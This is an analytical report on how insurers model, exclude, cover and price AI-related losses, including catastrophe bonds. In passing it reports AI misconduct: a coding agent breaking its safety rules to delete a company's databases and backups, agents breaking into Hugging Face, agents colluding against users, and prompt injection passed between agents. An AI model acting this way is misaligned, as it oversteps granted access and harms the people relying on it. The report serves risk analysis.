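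AI agents also share cloud hosts and software tools. Trout and colleagues say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. They also mention a flaw that exposed customer data and affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce tool. Security researchers found most known flaws of this kind before criminals exploited them widely.

Many customers can also suffer losses at once without sharing a supplier. Models from different companies can have the same weakness, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, and one agent may pass those instructions on to others. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. A change in the law can also raise the cost of many unrelated claims at once, for example if an appeal court makes companies liable for whatever their chatbots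 tell customers. Unexpected legal changes helped bring parts of American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

The last source is the interaction of many agents, even though each may be working as its developer intended. They might interfere with each other, pursue conflicting goals or collude against their users. Trading algorithms have already caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which apparently made the character easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time, so modellers have little research to draw on.

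### What modellers have built

CyberCube published the most detailed map of AI losses on 1 September 2026. It sorts them into six "event families".

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulation and protected information | The way developers build or train the AI creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from the AI | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
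| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a harmful decision itself | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI, or trick it | A faked video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | The model or something it runs on fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Fable 5 |

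Laux and colleagues classify the risk into six families but give no frequency or modelled loss for any of them, although in their subtitle they promise a framework for "quantifying" it. They also provide a grid that sets the six families against eleven types of insurance policy, so that an insurer can mark whether each policy covers the loss, excludes it or leaves it unclear. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, points out that all the squares are blank, and calls the grid the report's most useful page because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. He is right that CyberCube can't fill it in for everyone. But a completed grid would only show an insurer which policies might pay, not how many would pay at once.

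Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter wrote a series of papers on how AI affects cyber accumulation. The papers contain arguments about the models but no new model of AI failure. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, has produced a framework for thinking about AI liabilities. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the broker thinks existing approaches struggle with failures that spread through shared models, because these failures are less clearly bounded in place and time than natural disasters.

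Moody's has a calibrated model of a closely related event, a cloud outage. In *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, Uddagiri describes simulated outages, both accidental and malicious, with estimates of their frequency and severity. The product also includes fixed scenarios for disruption at named technology companies. In its model of attackers, AI shortens the time they need to exploit a flaw. Uddagiri describes no simulation of a failure at a company that provides AI models.

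Mican writes in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that an Amazon outage of about 14 hours in October 2025 served as validation for an earlier version of Moody's cloud model. A single outage can test the model's estimate of who loses service and for how long, but it is poor evidence of how often outages happen.

The Decoder reports that Verisk uses generative AI to simulate extreme wind and rain together. This may improve the firm's weather models, but it doesn't estimate losses from AI.

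Someone might build the missing AI model by following the cloud model, at least for outages. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and accounts of past failures. A modeller could count the short outages and use them to estimate the frequency of long ones, much as seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones. The estimate would be rough, since the longest outages may have different causes from the short ones. Bad output is harder to model, because nobody has a scale for it like hours of downtime or earthquake magnitude. The share of wrong answers would not be enough, since a flaw that affects one question in a million could still be ruinous if the question is about a drug dose.

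### Is AI a single point of failure?

In 2025 Guy Carpenter's analysts told a meeting of actuaries in Toronto that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually matters in catastrophe modelling. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the analysts had consulted two leading cyber modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, and both agreed. Too few organisations depended on AI, or it affected too little of their revenue, for its failure to be a catastrophe.

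The analysts did expect AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more severe. One of them, Matthew Berninger, said that if an attacker could go from ten attacks a week to 100, this "could start to look like an aggregation". They also accepted that an outage at a company such as OpenAI could affect many customers at once. Their claim was about the size of the effect in 2025.

That claim can go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. By September 2026, CyberCube's own report included AI as a single point of failure and described thousands of organisations as relying on a handful of models. However, spending is only a rough guide to dependence. A law firm that uses AI to draft letters can manage without it for a day, but an online shop whose AI agents handle every order may have to close.

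Leung and colleagues take the opposite position to Guy Carpenter. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few model providers is the only threat that poses a really new problem for insurability. Their criteria for an insurable risk include independent losses and premiums that customers can afford, and they argue that a failure at a model provider meets neither criterion.

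The thousand-policy example shows how the first problem causes the second. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover the 1-in-200-year total loss, and its investors expect a return of 10% a year on that capital. If losses are independent, it needs about $9 million beyond its expected claims, and the return on that capital adds $900 to the $10,000 each customer pays for those claims. With the shared failure, it needs about $490 million, which adds $49,000. The premium rises from about $10,900 to $59,000, although the average loss is the same. An insurer that also covers hurricanes and car accidents could charge less, because the same capital can support risks that rarely cause large losses at the same time.

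Policy limits cap what an insurer can owe, so Leung and colleagues go too far in calling the maximum loss unbounded. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, can't owe more than $1 billion in claims, even though losses across the economy may have no obvious ceiling. Leung and colleagues describe a barrier to insurance and don't estimate how likely the failure is.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He thinks they can't price a mistake by a model provider that leads to thousands of claims. The shared failure in the example also costs $500 million, but an insurer may not know whether 100 or 900 of its small customers use the same model, whereas it can look up the size of a single large policy in its own books.

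The two sides are partly discussing different events. CyberCube's definition of a single point of failure, which Actuarial Review quotes, covers incidents that disrupt many businesses' operations. A model that stays online and gives every customer the same bad advice might not meet that definition, but it could still cause thousands of liability claims. Guy Carpenter's argument is therefore stronger for outages than for bad output.

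### Backups and patches

Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. If 400 of the 500 customers in the example could switch in time, the shared failure would cost $100 million instead of $500 million. Switching works only if the backup has enough capacity for everyone who needs it and doesn't run on the same cloud as the model it replaces.

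A backup model also helps much less with bad output than with an outage. Software can easily detect that a model has stopped responding, but it had no simple way to detect that GPT-4o had become too agreeable. The backup may also share the first model's faults. Researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St Gallen warn that losses can spread even where providers differ (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). One possible reason is that developers compete on the same tests, which Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re thinks can make their models more alike, as Rosanes reported in an earlier article.

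Rapid patching shortens a failure. Trout and colleagues consider this an underappreciated advantage of AI, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do damage. Harm from asbestos, by contrast, built up for decades. If a flaw causes harm at a steady rate, fixing it after a week instead of a year prevents 98% of the harm. But a faulty agent that can send payments may do most of its damage in the first hour. Frequent updates also give a provider more chances to send a new fault to many customers at once, as CrowdStrike did with its security software.

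### What do customers use it for?

The cost of an AI failure depends on what customers use the model for, so an insurer can't estimate it from the failure rate alone. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. Suppose a scan finds that 500 policyholders use the same model. If all of them let it approve payments, a failure might cost $500 million, or $1 million each. If only 50 do and the other 450 just use it to tidy up emails, the cost might be closer to $50 million.

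Some customers may not know they depend on an AI model, because it is inside software they buy from someone else. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same providers, clouds, tools and data sources. Market shares are a poor substitute for this tracking, since an insurer that specializes in hospitals or law firms may have customers who all bought the same product.

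An insurer can ask about AI on its application form. Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete, because companies change how they use AI so quickly. They recommend that insurers monitor customers' systems from the inside, and more often than at each annual renewal. Customers would have to consent, and those with the most careless practices may be the least willing.

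## How do insurers cover and price AI risks today?

Most insurance policies that might have to pay for an AI loss don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues report that this "silent coverage" made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, and that much terrorism insurance was also silent before September 2001. Insurers have charged little or nothing for silent AI coverage. General liability insurers don't yet model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to a report that Carrier Management (2026) summarizes.

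When a business insurance policy doesn't mention AI, that usually helps the customer. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that business policies promise broad cover, which includes new kinds of accident unless the policy excludes them. But each policy pays only for a particular kind of event, and AI losses don't always involve one.

### Three claims

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million. It says that an AI summary in Google's search results contained a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled their contracts. A company facing a claim like this would probably turn first to its general liability policy, which covers injuries, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A media liability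 policy might cover it too.

It is harder to tell which policy covers a chatbot's false promise to a customer. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, but nobody was hurt or defamed, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't cover such a claim even without an AI exclusion. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, is a better fit because it pays for mistakes in a company's services. National Law Review warns that a cyber policy may cover a hack but not a wrong answer.

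The second kind of claim arises when an agent does something nobody authorized. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent broke its safety rules, but it used a valid access token with too many permissions. Cyber policies are generally written on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, and there was no intruder in this case.

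The same problem arises if a company's AI purchasing agent mistakenly sends $200,000 to the wrong supplier. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, and this may be neither. If the agent was spending a client's money, the client could claim against the company, and the company's professional liability policy might cover the claim. If the money was the company's own, possibly no policy would cover the loss.

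In the third kind of claim, an outsider uses AI to attack a company. The victim is in a fairly strong position because, as the law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), typical cyber policies cover unauthorized access and malicious code whoever or whatever is responsible. The main exception is state-sponsored attacks, which insurers now widely exclude.

AI may change the kind of cover that matters, though. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* describes what the security firm Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent encrypted the victim's data and discarded the key, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. Cover for ransom payments would not have helped the victim, who needed cover for lost data and business interruption.

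Fraud that uses a faked video of an executive can involve two policies. Leung and colleagues note that a deepfake endorsement (an amendment to a policy) may pay the cost of responding, but whether the company recovers the stolen money still depends on the wording of its crime policy.

### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of them.

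| Form | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove general liability cover for a chatbot's defamatory statement. If someone was injured after a chatbot gave dangerous advice, CG 40 47 would exclude the claim but CG 40 48 wouldn't. None of the forms would make much difference to losses like Air Canada's or PocketOS's, because general liability policies were unlikely to pay for them anyway.

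The phrase "arising out of" can apply broadly. An insurer may only have to show that AI was closely enough connected to an injury, not that it was the only cause. Leung and colleagues count only three of their 55 AI threats as directly excluded by CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, but warn that a literal reading could exclude many more.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. It covers any system that has learned from data and can create content such as text, images or code, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an agent that can spend money. Because the definition is wide enough to include predictive text, policyholders could argue that the exclusion is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer.

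W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes much further. It applies to directors and officers, professional liability and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Read literally, it could exclude a claim against a company that had never used AI but whose supplier had. Leung and colleagues judge that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. Berkley has made a separate filing for general liability and other policies.

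The Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). The exact scope of these requests is harder to establish because insurers' state filings aren't always public. Leung and colleagues had to rely on press summaries for some of the filings, and counted only three excluded threats.

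An insurer can also reduce cover without an AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may do so quietly, by revising their basic policy forms and narrowing definitions.

### Permission to exclude and actual exclusions

Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. That figure doesn't show how often insurers use the exclusions. Filing a form with a regulator gives an insurer the option to add the exclusion to its policies, but a customer is affected only once the insurer has added it to that customer's policy.

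AIG has filed AI exclusions but may not use them. It told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them, according to AI Central. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, lists AIG and Chubb among a growing group of insurers that can choose to use the Verisk forms. An AIG spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Its filings are therefore weak evidence that it intends to exclude AI risks.

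Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the Verisk wording or something broader. This is probably true only if they count insurers that have permission to use the wording but haven't yet used it. In August 2026 Jergler quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who had seen filings increase and expected insurers to start using the forms soon. This suggests that few had started by then. None of these accounts gives the number of policies that carry an exclusion. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect figures on AI cover from insurers, and these should include a count of exclusions.

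Brokers are trying to keep that number low. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in autumn 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs insisted on the exclusion. That threat is most effective while other insurers still offer silent coverage.

### Policies that name AI

Some insurers sell affirmative coverage, which expressly names AI risks. Much of the published information about this market comes from companies that profit from it. Trout and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed report of 2026, disclose that their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells one of the policies. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers, but they relied on public descriptions of the products because the contracts are generally confidential.

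| Seller | What triggers payment, as publicly described | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed | 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | April 2025 |
| AIUC | An agent's false statements, infringement of intellectual property or data leaks | July 2025 |
| Coalition | A deepfake, for the cost of responding | December 2025 |
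| Testudo | AI liability claims against mid-sized companies | January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability claims against small businesses | March 2026 |

Munich Re's product covers a company's guarantee of how well its AI model will perform, whereas a liability policy usually pays only when someone makes a claim against the company. Suppose a software company guarantees its customers that its model will detect 95% of fraudulent payments. If the model detects only 90%, the company owes its customers compensation, and Munich Re covers that cost. Because a measured shortfall triggers the payment, the customers don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

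Munich Re and AIUC offer limits of up to $50 million, and Armilla up to $25 million. Many endorsements that add AI cover to a cyber policy have a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss, so the AI cover may be much smaller than the policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Exclusions in the affirmative policies are hard to compare without the contracts. Some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, and Leung and colleagues found no product publicly advertised as covering such an event across a whole portfolio. They also counted how many of their 55 threats each seller claims to cover, from 12 for aiSure to 44 for AIUC. These counts reflect marketing as much as actual coverage, since sellers may advertise cover for a threat that their contracts cover only in part.

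Policies for AI risks often depend on tests done before the sale. AIUC ties its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company must pass an audit and reach set scores in performance tests, which it repeats every quarter. Underwriters also want to know whether the system deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a better incentive to test carefully than ordinary auditors, because insurers pay if they are wrong. This is less true of AIUC, Armilla and Testudo, which are managing general agents. They design and sell policies, but other insurers, often in the Lloyd's market, pay the claims. An agent with lenient tests might eventually lose those insurers' backing, but unless its pay depends on claims, it can earn commission until then.

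### How to arrive at a premium of $86,000

Suppose an insurer thinks that a customer has a 2% chance of making a claim this year, and that the average claim would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000. The insurer adds $20,000 because it might have underestimated the risk. Expenses take 30% of the premium, so the remaining 70% has to provide that $60,000:

$60,000 / (1 − 0.30) = $85,714.

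The premium is about $86,000, more than twice the expected loss. If the chance of a claim is really 3%, the $20,000 charge for uncertainty lets the insurer break even. If it is 4%, the insurer loses an average of $20,000 a year on each such policy.

The insurer might not notice the mistake for some time. With 100 such customers, it expects two claims a year. If the true chance of a claim is 4%, it should expect four, but it still has a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer in the first year.

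Trout and colleagues propose a formula that also adjusts for how much the customer uses AI, how the system is built, the customer's industry and the chance of correlated losses. Usage matters because it can change quickly. If the customer doubles its use of AI after buying the policy and claims rise in proportion, the expected loss doubles to $80,000, but the insurer still has only $60,000 to cover it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage figures from model providers and charge accordingly, as some motor insurers do with driving data.

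Insurers can also charge less for customers with safeguards. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and a 25% discount here would reduce the premium to about $64,300. Assuming the charge for uncertainty and the rate of expenses stay the same, that price is justified if the safeguards cut the chance of a claim from 2% to 1.25%, which the insurer would have to verify.

### Do test scores predict claims?

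Since hardly any claims records exist, Trout and colleagues recommend using test results instead. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails at the kind of work it will do for the customer. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, shows how much damage a failure could do.

Unlike past claims, tests measure the system as it is now. They can also reveal differences between customers whom a claims record would put in the same group. For example, researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models made by different companies got very different results, apparently because the safeguards differed. An insurer that charged every developer the industry average would ignore these differences.

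Tests measure how often an AI system makes errors, but insurers need to know how often those errors lead to claims. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year and tests show that 0.5% of its answers are wrong, or 5,000 a year. If one wrong answer in 250,000 leads to a claim, the chance of a claim is about 2% a year. The tests don't measure that second rate, which depends on what people ask, whether they act on the answer, and whether they sue. If the rate is actually one in 50,000, the chance of a claim is nearly 10% a year, even though the test score is the same.

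A better score reduces claims in proportion only if the remaining errors are no more harmful than those the developer fixed. Fixing thousands of trivial mistakes may raise the score a lot without preventing any lawsuits.

Red teaming comes closer to establishing a minimum for the worst-case loss than a maximum, though Trout and colleagues also say it establishes the upper end of possible losses. If testers persuade an agent to leak 10,000 customer records, the worst possible leak is at least that large. But when testers fail, someone with more time or a new method may still succeed.

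*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing insurance using records of an AI agent's actions, such as what data it read and whether someone could undo its changes. The researchers found that their categories covered the main kinds of loss in a public database of cyber incidents. But they say they don't estimate how often AI agents cause claims, so this check doesn't show that the method can set a price.

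Experience with cyber insurance gives some indirect support for careful selection. Trout and colleagues compare the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged, and they attribute this partly to better underwriting. But because the insurers are grouped by their results, luck would produce a gap even if all of them were equally careful. Stronger evidence is that Beazley and Corvus, which help customers improve their security, report similarly low loss ratios, but they are only two companies.

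The most direct way to test whether scores predict claims would be to record each customer's score when a policy starts and compare the claims of high and low scorers a few years later. AIUC could do this with its own customers, but its tests change so often that scores from 2026 and 2028 may not be comparable.

### Old data and missing data

An estimate of how often AI incidents happen can go out of date as the number of incidents rises and the rate per use falls. The AIUC staff on Trout and colleagues' team built one index of public incidents involving the most advanced AI and another of how much people used it. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%. Over the two years, incidents quadrupled and use rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

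If those figures are right, an insurer that used the 2023 incident count to predict 2025 would have expected a quarter of the true number, while one that used the 2023 rate per unit of use would have expected five times too many. The report cautions that the data are noisy and cover a short period. The incidents also include many that no insurer would have to pay for.

Data on the cost of a claim stay useful for longer. A court has no obvious reason to award more for a data breach caused by software than for one caused by an employee, so an insurer can start with the cost of past breaches by employees. This works less well for new uses of AI. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the current lawsuits over deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, far more than a claim over an airline discount.

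Leung and colleagues found in mid-2026 that no seller of affirmative cover had published a record of its losses. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years by then. Munich Re has been in the market since 2018 but doesn't publish separate results for its aiSure cover.

The figures that do exist cover AI incidents and lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) reports that Verisk's analysts judged that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 could have had some effect on insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a Gallagher Re report, produced with MIT and Testudo, which found that US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978%, or nearly elevenfold, from 2021 to 2025. However, little generative AI was in use in 2021, and Testudo sells insurance against such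 lawsuits.

In a survey reported in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026), one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those clients were fully covered. But an insurer can't calculate a claim rate from these answers, because a broker with one affected client out of 500 counts the same as one with ten out of 20.

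Incident reports suggest that insurers aren't concentrating on the most common losses. A companion study by Leung and colleagues compared what insurers publicly claim to cover with 3,054 incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Seven cover model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Drift may be more common than the reports suggest, because a company whose model slowly gets worse has little reason to tell the public.

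### What AI developers can buy

The largest AI developers have the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, and some also buy specialist AI cover. The limits on these policies are small compared with the claims the developers might face. Even if a $50 million policy had covered copyright claims over training data, it would have paid only one thirtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer would need 20 policies of that size to get $1 billion of cover, and one bad accident could exhaust them all.

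George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI developers would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialize in AI put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in a large figure, but Marsh also says too little cover is available, so the shortage is plausible. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and wording. Their forecast excludes the largest catastrophes.

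Although AI developers can pay many claims themselves, they buy small policies, partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined their systems. A policy is some evidence of such an examination, but like the nuclear insurers' premiums, it gives no information about losses above its limit.

### After the agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. Insurers mostly responded by clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, which drew on interviews with eight executives, as well as analysts. QBE said its cyber policies still cover ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

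Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, such as one for losses that a single model or platform causes at many organizations. An insurer might also classify a costly decision by an AI agent as something other than a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. Verisk is considering optional exclusions for agents, in addition to those for generative AI.

According to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, insurers have started to distinguish AI that people supervise from systems that act with little or no supervision. The article suggests that insurers ask customers whether a named person is responsible for each autonomous system, and what prevents an agent from reaching data it doesn't need. PocketOS's insurer might have found the token with too many permissions if it had asked the second question.

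The company that runs a rogue agent is less likely to be covered than the victim. Stewarts wrote in December that few cyber insurers had adopted AI exclusions that would have affected a victim in Hugging Face's position. But the operator's cyber policy won't automatically pay for an attack on someone else. It might if it covers "system failure", though it is hard to argue that a system failed when the agent was acting outside the operator's systems. The operator's professional liability policy generally covers a claim only if it alleges that the operator itself did something wrong, such as failing to isolate the agent properly.

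Many liability policies also exclude harm that the customer "expected or intended". National Law Review's *Rogue AI* reports that insurers consider it an open question whether this applies when an AI system causes harm on its own, but argues that the ordinary rules of interpretation favour the customer. An agent may plan an attack in detail without anyone at the company intending it. The answer is less clear if the company had seen earlier agents try the same thing, because an insurer could then argue that the company expected the harm.

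## Can the price of insuring an AI catastrophe reveal its probability?

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear insurers' premiums implied a better estimate of the risk than government engineers had calculated. Developers and regulators could use a similar price for AI catastrophe risk, but insurers sell too little cover against it to provide one. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes getting the price from investors instead, through AI catastrophe bonds, which would work much like the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

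### How the bonds would work

An AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and keep investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would pay for the damage with some or all of the investors' money, and they would lose that amount.

The bond's terms have to define the catastrophe. A court award of damages is an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about who was at fault but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. For early bonds, Reti and Weil suggest that a technical event could move the money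 into escrow, with payment only after a court confirms liability. They want independent audits of the trigger but don't say who would decide whether the technical event has happened.

To reward safety, they would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent rating of its safety practices. Developers would have to publish risk figures and accept outside audits. The sums are small, though. Reti and Weil imagine five developers each paying about $10 million a year, enough to support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. They note that the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so a surcharge of a few million would be a weak incentive. The publicity from a bad rating might matter more. (Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, so he might benefit from demand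 for such ratings.)

### What a price of 8% could mean

Suppose investors in a catastrophe bond demand 8 percentage points a year above the risk-free interest rate. If this extra return is usually two to four times the expected loss, the expected loss is between 2% and 4% a year. The annual chance of a payout is the same if every payout takes the whole bond, and twice as high if a payout typically takes half.

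Reti and Weil calculate in the other direction, from expected loss to price. They assume an expected loss of 2%, add four to six times that amount as a reward for risk, and arrive at a coupon of 10% to 14%. Because they assumed the 2%, the coupon isn't evidence of what investors believe. The expected loss inferred from a price also depends on how the multiple is defined. With a multiple of four, a price of 8% implies an expected loss of 2% if the whole price is four times the expected loss, but 1.6% if the reward alone is four times the expected loss, as in their formula.

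The table shows how much the implied probability depends on other assumptions when the price is 8% and a payout takes the whole bond.

| Assumption | Implied annual chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Investors want no reward for risk | 8% |
| Price is twice the expected loss | 4% |
| Price is four times the expected loss | 2% |
| Twice, and the trigger misses half of catastrophes | 8% |
| Four times, and half of payouts are false alarms | 1% |

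The reward for risk is hard to estimate because there are no earlier AI bonds to compare with. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares. An investor who minds losing a dollar in a crash as much as losing three dollars in an ordinary year would want 6% for bearing a 2% chance of loss. Another investor who thinks the chance is 6% and doesn't worry about crashes would also want 6%, so the price alone doesn't show which probability an investor believes. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but those investors would want the bond to cover the cost of the hedge.

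A small bond issue also needs only a few buyers, and they will be the investors who accept the lowest return, often because they are the most optimistic. If few people trade the bond afterwards, more pessimistic investors have little influence on its price.

Developers know more about their own systems than investors do, which can distort the price further. Suppose half of developers have a 1% annual chance of causing a payout and half have a 5% chance, and investors can't tell them apart. If investors charge three times the average expected loss, every developer pays 9%. That is nine times the safer developers' expected loss, so they might choose not to issue bonds. Investors would then charge the rest 15%, an increase of two thirds, even though no developer had become more dangerous. A legal requirement to issue bonds, which Reti and Weil mention as an option, would keep the safer developers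 from leaving the market.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This is doubtful, because deals fail for many reasons. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), the lawyer Brad Adderley says that only two of the four or five casualty sidecars he worked on the previous year came to market. In these deals, investors share an insurer's liability risks. He blames the time and difficulty involved, as well as uncertainty about extreme losses.

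Comparisons between developers may be more reliable than any single price. If investors demand 8% from one developer and 12% from another on identical terms, they probably think the second is about one and a half times as risky, whatever multiple they apply to both. But the comparison has to use the bonds' market prices, because the coupons depend partly on the safety rating. If the coupon is 8 points above the risk-free rate and investors want 10, a one-year bond will sell for about 98 cents on the dollar.

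*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports, from conversations with insurers, that compulsory cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, if the limit were no more than a few hundred million dollars. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. At the usual loss ratios of 40% to 60%, the price for AI cover would imply an expected annual loss of 2.4% to 6% of the limit. The expected loss is probably lower than that, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand and so would probably aim for a lower loss ratio. The 6% to 10% is also an estimate rather than a market price, since nobody has had to buy such a policy.

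### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

An AI catastrophe could also ruin the insurer meant to pay for it. Trout and colleagues report that AI-related companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500 share index's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. If the stock market crashed, even an insurer with no AI policies would lose money on its investments. A bond is safer in this respect, because investors have already handed over the money.

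A catastrophe bond can't pay out more than investors put in, so a $500 million bond should have the same price whether the catastrophe it covers would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, if both are equally likely. Investors couldn't easily cover the larger sum. All the catastrophe bonds in circulation are worth about $66 billion, according to *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*, a Greek business article from newmoney, while Trout and colleagues consider AI disasters with direct losses of hundreds of billions.

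A price also leaves out any disaster after which money would be worthless. Suppose there is a 2% annual chance of a catastrophe that triggers the bond and a further 1% chance of one that kills everyone. An investor has no financial reason to charge for the 1% risk, so the bond's price would reflect only the 2% risk.

Weil offers a partial answer in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He would change the law so that people could sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" events. According to Trout and colleagues, he wants larger punitive damages to reflect the greater loss that could have happened. Suppose an accident does $100 million of damage and had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add $1 billion, the expected value of that larger loss. Developers and their investors would then have a financial reason to worry about disasters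 too large to compensate. But the court would have to supply the one in 1,000 figure, so the price would partly reflect the court's own estimate.

Liability affects the price of insuring smaller disasters too. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause. A developer that courts would never hold responsible could buy liability cover very cheaply, however dangerous its systems were.

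### Testing, and a mutual insurer

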